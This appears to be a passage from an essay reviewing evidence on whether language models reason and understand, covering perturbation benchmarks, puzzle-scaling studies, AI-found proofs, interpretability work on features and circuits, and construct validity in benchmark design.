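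Reasoning models were so new that Fodor knew of no significant published evaluation of them, but he doubted that they had overcome these limits. In his view, they learn to imitate reasoning steps from their training data and combine them by rules of thumb. This may help with some problems, but he saw no reason it would make a model learn the underlying structure. He wanted independent tests on novel problems before anyone took OpenAI's rising scores as evidence that general ability had improved to a similar degree.

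### New numbers and irrelevant facts

Some of Fodor's main evidence comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which used questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems that require only basic arithmetic. The researchers turned 100 of these questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Fodor summarizes the result as a drop in scores of 1 to 9 points, although a few small models lost more.

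In another test, the researchers added a fact that seems relevant but isn't. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant fact |
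|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Phi-3-mini scored over 65 points lower on questions that included an irrelevant fact than on the whole of GSM8K, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored about 17 points lower. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

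The evidence from changing names and numbers in the questions is weaker than it looks. A model with a true accuracy of 88% can easily score 6 points higher or lower on a random set of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops they found are not statistically significant under a test proposed by Ivanova and colleagues, which accounts for this variation. That test may be too strict, since the new versions are made from the same 100 questions, and an unusually easy or hard set would shift the original and new scores by similar amounts.

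*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed the benchmark with a method that accounts for differences between questions and found a significant effect for only 8 of 20 models. It also found that the new versions of the questions tend to contain larger numbers, which explains some or all of the drop in several cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this objection and reported that two of their models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. The later analysis nevertheless lists weak arithmetic among the causes of failure, along with losing track of which number belongs to which thing. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

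Adding irrelevant facts lowers scores by too much to be chance, but some of the questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins", and o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items. A person might well do the same, since people usually mention a fact in a question because it matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on these questions.

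Other errors are harder to excuse. In one question, a customer buys school supplies at today's prices. The question also includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

These results support Fodor's view of the weaker models better than his doubts about reasoning models. Adding two conditions more than halved Phi-3-mini's score but lowered o1-preview's by only 2 points from its score on the original questions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 questions in seven ways, each to several degrees. Adding distracting text made the score collapse only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

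### Longer puzzles

Extra conditions can make a word problem harder in several ways at once. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles that they could lengthen without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The minimum number of moves for *n* disks is 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1, which is 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

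Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of different sizes. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. They did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their output limits. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when they were given a method for solving it and only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

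Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote. The most damaging objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The researchers had included such puzzles and counted them as failures. Lawsen also pointed out that, at about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes some 82,000 tokens, but Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000. In an informal replication, a model stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so to avoid a very long answer. In a small number of trials, Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one.

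Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles from their revised version, and their main finding still held. Models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, they typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 of 255, long before the limit on output mattered.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of mistakes seems to rise as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle gets bigger, so a steady rate of small slips doesn't explain its failures. A model that gets one move in 40 wrong would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks only about 46% of the time (0.975 to the 31st power), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time.

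Asking a model for a program, as Lawsen did, tests a different ability from asking it to list the moves, as Shojaee and colleagues did. A model that writes a correct program knows the method, or at least remembers a program that appears in many textbooks. To list the moves, it has to carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues defend asking for the list by comparing themselves to a teacher who makes students do integrals by hand even though software could do them. But many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake in 255 moves without disks to look at, and the researchers did not test people.

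The failures on the short River Crossing puzzle are better evidence for Fodor's view. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. If so, a model's success depended more on how familiar the puzzle was than on how many moves it took.

### Rules that go against familiar text

Testers concerned about familiarity can choose tasks in which familiar patterns lead to wrong answers. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen rules for invented languages without any examples of correct output. They tested the models with and without written reasoning and collected 50 outputs per rule from each. To check whether the models had seen the tasks before, they searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found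 only one of the phrases, and it appeared in unrelated contexts.

In one experiment, researchers gave the models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt included the list but asked for an ordinary English story. Another presented the pairs as parts of words in a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's typical output, rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs after the first prompt and 57% after the second. A model that only repeated what it had read would have used them about equally often after both prompts. Llama, which was trained only to predict text, was the one model that showed no reliable difference between the two.

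Another rule required models to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with "-qw". When Zimmerman and colleagues also asked for the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less closely related verbs, even though neighbouring verbs in ordinary text tend to have related meanings.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one task, "-jx" marks the present tense in the first language and the past tense in the second, so copying the ending changes the tense. All the models came closer to the correct translation on this task than random strings did. In another task, the correct answer is mainly digits and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen typically scored 0.65 when it wrote out its reasoning, and it occasionally produced the exact answer. GPT-4o typically scored 0.06,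 and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that models understand as people do, but they conclude that at least some models form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction. This goes beyond the surface patterns that critics have in mind when they call models "stochastic parrots". The conclusion seems right, because a habit learned from ordinary text would lower a model's score on these tasks. But most of the models did far worse with unfamiliar symbols, so they still depended heavily on familiar forms. The results also don't refute Fodor, who accepts that models learn complex patterns but doubts that they apply them reliably.

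### Stories about other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who understand false beliefs say that Sally will look in the basket. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 passed tests like this but failed after small changes, such as making the container transparent so that the character could see inside.

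In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case newer models had trained on the originals. They gave 14 questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without reasoning. On ten of the questions, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without it.

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected its answer, citing the fact that Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models find a solution they were already capable of finding.

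All the models did badly on the other four questions, and only GPT-5 got any marks on them. Two involve transparent containers, and two have objects on top of things instead of inside them. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu will see the flower on the suitcase after coming back, but Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as "a classic false belief task".

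This looks very much like a shortcut. De Haan and colleagues consider that explanation but prefer another, that people solve these stories by picturing the scene, which is hard for models. Testers could try to tell these explanations apart by asking a model whether someone entering the room can see a flower on top of a suitcase. If it answers yes but still gives the wrong answer about Adu, it has the necessary knowledge and isn't using it.

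Results from an earlier paper by Kim and colleagues, cited by de Haan and colleagues, also suggest a shortcut. On one benchmark, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 100% of the questions about false beliefs right but only 36% of those about true beliefs. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 38.5% and 80.5% respectively. o1-preview has the better average, but it apparently answers as if characters are mistaken even when they are not. It would have got a perfect score on a benchmark with only false-belief stories.

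### Problems that nobody had solved

Any question with a known answer leaves some doubt about whether a model has seen it or something close to it. An unsolved problem removes most of this doubt, because its solution could not have been in the training data. In 2026 AI models solved several famous unsolved problems, and two of them are directly relevant to Fodor's forecast.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a suitably scaled square grid give slightly more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

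The other result concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with *n* statements that can each be true or false. Each condition in the problem involves up to three of the statements, and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination of true and false takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts, which is about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 statements. Faster methods existed, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

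OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation on 26 October 2026, which The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that it came with a proof checked by the program Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model had found the central method on 16 October without human input. Neither refutation settles the P versus NP problem, which is in effect the question of whether 3-SAT can be solved in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

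These results rule out recall of a stored answer. Relying on familiar text would even have favored the wrong conclusion, since many published results in computer science assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. Fodor objected to FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems with numerical answers, because nobody checks the model's reasoning, so it might reach the right number by a clever rule of thumb. That objection doesn't apply to these results, because the answers are proofs whose reasoning was checked by mathematicians or Lean.

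The models may still have combined steps they had seen before, as Fodor might reply, but mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known techniques. If combining familiar steps can settle problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, then saying that a model does this no longer identifies a limit on what it can do. Fodor asked for independent checks on novel problems, and in mathematics those checks have contradicted his forecast.

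His warning about reading general ability from a score has held up better. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, so it can't show how often the model succeeds or whether it would handle Adu's flower correctly. At least two of the three proofs also came from internal models, so they are weak evidence of what a public model's score means. A model's competence can still be very uneven, as the earlier failures on easy questions show, and its answers may be unreliable over repeated tries.

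The proofs also don't show that the models understand mathematics as people do. A mathematician who found the 3-SAT method could normally also explain why it works, adapt it to a related problem and recognize where it would fail. Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, but it doesn't test these abilities.

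## What is found inside models when they answer correctly

Changing a question can show whether a model's method still works after the change, but the tester still has to guess what the method is. Researchers can also look inside the model. They can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers, and run it again to see how the answer changes. They have found general methods and crude shortcuts, often both used on the same question.

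### Features, circuits and interventions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's internal state, the list of numbers that probes read. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens into this state. The MLP layers between them are made up of units called neurons and process each token's state separately. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the state at the last layer.

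A feature is a pattern in these numbers that stands for some property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a bridge. On the most common theory, each feature is a direction. If *x* is the internal state and *w* is the direction, the strength of the feature is

*w* · *x* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>.

In a layer of *n* neurons, only *n* directions can all be at right angles to each other, but many more can be nearly so. According to the theory of superposition, models use these extra directions to hold more features than they have neurons. The features interfere slightly, which does little harm as long as few of them are active in any one text. But a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder,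 a second network that rebuilds the layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. They then check which texts make each number in the list large.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation. Beckmann and Queloz describe a simple one that completes repeated phrases. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats "Michael". One attention head, a component of an attention layer, has already marked "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". A later head finds the token with that mark and raises the probability of "Jordan". The circuit works equally well on random strings of tokens, so it doesn't depend on facts about Michael Jordan.

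To check whether a model uses a feature or merely contains it, researchers intervene by erasing, strengthening or replacing the feature, then watch the output. If the output changes as they predicted, they have much better evidence that the model relies on the feature.

### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

Concepts are the lowest of Beckmann and Queloz's three levels of understanding. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder. The feature is sensitive, because it responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It is also specific, because it reaches its highest values only when the bridge appears in the input, so it isn't a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

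The researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum to test whether it affects what the model writes. The model then turned every conversation to the bridge. When someone asked about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables.

This shows that the feature can influence the output. But its value never reaches ten times the normal maximum in ordinary use, so the result is weaker evidence of how much the feature contributes when a model correctly names the bridge. Sparse autoencoders can also mislead. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that these tools can produce interpretable features even from an untrained transformer with random parameters. Features that look meaningful are therefore not enough evidence without tests of their effects.

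More delicate interventions support the same conclusion. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The replacement worked only at about four times its natural strength, so this test was also somewhat artificial. But a model with a separate word list for each language would hardly respond to an English feature when prompted in Chinese.

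### Facts: a board the model never saw

The second level concerns facts, including facts that change. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter many squares. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves. It still produced legal moves when the researchers tested it on games with an opening they had left out of the training data, though a quarter of all possible games begin that way.

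Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. Their best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, but simple probes that looked for directions worked badly. Nanda and colleagues found that the simple probes did badly because they had looked for "black" and "white", while the model represents discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, simple probes read almost every square correctly.

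Both teams also altered the model's internal board, for instance by changing the colour of a disc. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one, so it uses the internal board to choose its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that it relied on this board less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules work well enough when few empty squares remain.

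Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary facts. When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku correctly answers "Austin". It could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". So it does use the fact that Dallas is in Texas, although the researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin operating in parallel.

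### Principles: adding on a circle

At Beckmann and Queloz's highest level of understanding, a model has a principle that covers many separate facts. Their example is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The researchers trained the network on some of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

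The network soon got every training sum right but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking". Here it occurred only when training also penalized large parameters, which favours compact methods. A test containing only the training sums would have given the network a score of 100% both before and after the jump.

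Nanda and colleagues switched off parts of the network at different points in training and found that a general method had formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorized sums. The jump came later, as the penalty removed the memorized sums.

The method treats each number as an angle. With *θ* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, the number *a* becomes a point on a circle with coordinates cos *θa* and sin *θa*. To add *a* and *b*, the network combines the coordinates by two rules from school trigonometry:

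cos *θ*(*a* + *b*) = cos *θa* cos *θb* − sin *θa* sin *θb*

sin *θ*(*a* + *b*) = sin *θa* cos *θb* + cos *θa* sin *θb*.

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos *θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 only if the angle comes back to zero. Because 126 steps around the circle end at the same point as 13, the sum is automatically taken modulo 113.

With only one circle, the right answer scores barely higher than the next best. With *k* = 1, the right answer 13 scores 1, but 12 and 14 both score about 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of *k*. With just two circles, *k* = 1 and *k* = 40, the right answer scores 2 and the next best about 1.91, so the gap grows from about 0.0015 to 0.09.

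The network has clearly learned more than a table of answers. It is less clear whether it understands addition, since a pocket calculator also has a general method, and the network cannot use its method to count apples or check a bill. Beckmann and Queloz argue most convincingly that training on separate examples can produce a rule that nobody programmed.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku does ordinary addition. They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which trains a replacement for the model's MLP layers that is easier to interpret. For each prompt, the method produces a graph showing which features influenced other features and the answer. Because the replacement is imperfect, the researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

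Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

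The combination works because one route supplies the last digit and the other estimates the sum. Given the last digit, the estimate only has to be within five of the true sum, and here it is off by three. The model has memorized the last digit that each pair of digits produces, as most people have, but it doesn't need to memorize the sum for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation showed the same two routes as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add in one way and learned to describe addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text. Asking a model how it reached an answer is therefore a poor way to find out, even when the method it describes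 is correct.

The last-digit feature also appears in text that does not look like addition, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature for 6 + 9 helps the model predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Haiku also uses sums as intermediate steps. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it has features that push it to say 9, and others that pass the 9 on to be multiplied. A set of memorized sums would not normally transfer to publication dates, so this reuse is some of the best evidence that the model has a general method.

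Other researchers describe addition in language models differently, though the accounts may be compatible. Subhash, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reports that models place numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add them by a version of the clock method. A circle with ten steps gives the last digit, and the position along the line gives the rough size. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which is about ordinary arithmetic despite its title, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. The researchers could selectively alter one digit of the answer by changing the group for that digit.

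### Good routes without a good map

In other experiments, models performed almost perfectly without a coherent picture of their subject. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" or "north". The researchers made three training sets: one of shortest routes, one of shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one of random walks.

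All three models gave valid directions between new pairs of places at least 96% of the time. A probe could also usually read the current intersection from the models' internal activity. They seemed to have learned the map, by the standards applied to Othello-GPT before anyone had changed its activations to test what they did.

Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test, the same-place test. If two routes with the same destination reach the same intersection, the same continuations should be possible from there. The researchers checked whether the models accepted the same continuations after both routes, counting a turn as accepted if its probability was above 1%. They also tested what happened when they replaced some of a model's turns with other legal turns, as if the driver had met a detour. The table shows the results. A perfect score on the same-place test is 1.

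| Training routes | Probe finds location | Same-place test | Valid, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The drop from 99% to 69% suggests that a single detour usually ruined the model's route. The shortest routes have about 38 turns on average, so if each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 68% of routes contain no detour (0.99 to the 38th power), which is almost the same as the model's success rate.

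The model trained on random walks did far better, probably because it had seen many routes that wandered off course. But its map was wrong too. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its directions, the map had streets with impossible orientations that crossed over other streets. Random errors alone don't explain this, because a map made from correct directions with the same rate of random errors was much closer to the real one. Yet the model still reached its destination 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced, so an incoherent map does not always make a model fragile.

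The researchers found a similar gap in language models. GPT-4 solved all their logic puzzles about three people in three seats when the clues determined who sat where. When two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, GPT-4 often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 on the same-place test. The best of the eight models scored 0.53 according to the paper's table, although its text says none scored above 40%. All eight models are now old, and the results don't show how a current reasoning model would do.

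Othello results from Vafa and colleagues cast doubt on Beckmann and Queloz's interpretation of Othello-GPT. One version of the model was trained on random games and another on championship games. In the championship version, distant squares influenced which move the model chose, and Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that it grasped the board as a whole. But Vafa and colleagues found that this version did badly on their tests and failed immediately when they replaced some of its moves. The version trained on random games played almost perfectly despite such replacements. The influence of distant squares may reflect strategy, or the championship version may have learned irrelevant cues that happened to go with certain moves in expert games.

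### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts the motion of planets has learned the law of gravity. The astronomer Johannes Kepler had worked out that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained why, with a law that also applies to much else. By that law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

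*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to look for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. None made physical sense, and one made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. Finding the right formula should have been easy if the model had already learned something like Newton's law. With the same procedure, a simple predictor given the true masses, distances and speeds led to the correct law every time.

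They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although these models can state Newton's law. Every missing value could be calculated from the distances using that law, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and a person who didn't recognize them might also have done badly.

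In the same paper, the researchers further trained an Othello model to write out the whole board. Its boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. They conclude that models recover only "enough of" the board to choose a legal move. But a partial board is still useful for questions that the model did not originally train on. When the researchers taught transformers to say which colour had more discs, the one that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

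Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit model's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two, so the model had to learn their order from the data, and it learned it badly. A probe could recover the overall layout, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that represents positions this poorly cannot calculate distances accurately, and so cannot calculate gravity.

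Liu and colleagues built new models that took positions as ordinary numbers, and added small errors to the training data so that the models would learn to recover from their own mistakes. They varied how many past positions each model received. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from the model's internal activity, but the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. They call the 100-position model Keplerian and the two-position model Newtonian. The Keplerian models predicted more accurately, so choosing the model with the best score would have selected one that did not calculate forces.

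This result has two limitations. Liu and colleagues used probes but did not change a model's internal representation of force to see whether its predictions changed too. Their simplified data also gave every sun the same mass, so the models never had to learn how force depends on it. But the experiment suggests why Vafa and colleagues found no law of gravity. The planets in Vafa and colleagues' simulations did not pull on each other, so a model could predict every orbit using ellipses, without learning Newton's law. A model usually learns what its training rewards, which may be less than a person would need to know to get the same score.

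### Can researchers read single neurons?

Most of this work assumes that single neurons are too hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neurons are "typically polysemantic", meaning that each does several apparently unrelated jobs, so they used 30 million replacement features. Keller and Eisenmann, however, report that some neurons respond to specific concepts. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, regards MLP layers as fairly tractable already, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

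These views may conflict less than they seem to, because a layer can contain some neurons with one clear function and others with several. Some features may also need more than one direction. The Cognitive Revolution describes Goodfire's work on vision models, where the representation of a rabbit spans a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Balsam expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a model.

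If neurons turn out to be readable, researchers will depend less on replacement models, which may distort the original. Claims about how a model reaches its answers would then be easier to check. But this wouldn't show whether the model's method amounts to understanding, because a neuron with one clear function can still be part of a crude shortcut.

### Do mixed methods count against understanding?

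Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. They think that some of these mechanisms deserve to be called understanding, but that the mixture makes models less trustworthy than people. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice them, override them and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. In a model, many mechanisms run side by side with little central control, and a good score doesn't show which of them produced the answers.

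The 36 + 59 case suggests that combining different routes to an answer does not by itself count against a model's understanding. Neither route could find the sum alone, but together they give the right answer by a sound method. An engineer who estimates a result and then checks its last digit understands arithmetic as well as one who uses a single method. The direct link from Dallas to Austin doesn't count against understanding either, as long as it agrees with the longer route through Texas.

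A model can go wrong when a shortcut outweighs a better method. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on a circuit that handles the logic of simple arguments correctly. Other parts of the model respond to whether the statements are plausible, and these can override the circuit. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than a valid one that apples are fruits. Psychologists have found the same bias in people, so it doesn't show that the model has no grasp of logic. But researchers who find the right circuit also need to know how often it decides the answer when a shortcut favors a different one.

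One experiment suggests that researchers may be able to partly separate a model's memorization from its more general abilities. Merullo and colleagues looked for parameters that matter across many inputs and parameters that matter for only a few. Removing those that matter for only a few made models much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning and their ability to answer questions about a text in front of them. This supports the view that a model can understand one task and rely on memory for another, even when it scores equally well on both.

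### From small models to large ones

The clearest results come from the smallest models. The network that adds on a circle has one layer and was trained only for that task. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, fully verified a transformer that adds numbers of a fixed length, including the rare cases where such models often fail. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Othello also has fixed rules and a board of 64 squares, whereas most questions people ask a chatbot are about a world whose possible states nobody can fully list.

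Some findings do carry over to other models. Both the clock method and the digit circuits appear in general language models, and *Modular Arithmetic* found the digit circuits in models of different sizes. Yuan and Søgaard, whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, repeated the Othello work with larger models and found similar internal representations of the board. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does, which suggests that larger models may form more general concepts, though this compares only two models.

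The evidence from Haiku is also selective. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even these examples capture only a small part of what the model does. On prompts that gave no clear graph, the model might use methods as orderly as the one for addition, or a great many small rules that no simple graph can show.

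Current models also do much of their work in long written reasoning. An attribution graph explains how a model produced one token, but a long proof contains thousands of tokens. A researcher could trace many of them correctly and still not know why the model tried one line of argument and abandoned another.

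## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after

Researchers can't yet trace how a large model reaches most of its answers, so they usually have to judge its abilities from scores alone. Psychologists have long had the same problem with people, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, only how someone responds to a test. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) explained how to justify inferring a hidden quality, which it called a construct, from a test score. Researchers now apply this account to benchmarks.

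### Evidence for a quality nobody can observe

Some tests don't need a construct. An employer may ask applicants to manipulate blocks only because the scores predict how well people do the job. A spelling test may just sample the words pupils are supposed to know. According to Cronbach and Meehl, testers need construct validity when no outcome and no list of tasks fully defines what they want to measure. No outcome or list of tasks fully defines "mathematical reasoning" or "language understanding".

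Their main example is a test that supposedly measures how prone people are to anxiety. Its scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.) A test of academic ambition might give the same result. But ambition becomes an unlikely explanation when the scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

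A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same quality, and discriminant validity if they don't closely track measures of different qualities. Testers also want the items to cover everything they mean by the quality, and the scores to predict something outside the test, as in the sweating example.

Cronbach and Meehl add two checks that suit language models well. The first is to watch how people do the test. If many wrong answers in a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score may reflect poor reading rather than weak mathematics. The second is to see what coaching improves. If it improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test may still be a good measure of intellectual ability. If it improves only their scores, the test is a poor measure.

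A construct gets its meaning from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. People who accept different networks can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether a test measures the construct. For example, someone who counts only physical assault as aggression will reject a test that also picks up repressed hostility. People can disagree in the same way about whether a benchmark measures understanding, since philosophers disagree about what understanding requires.

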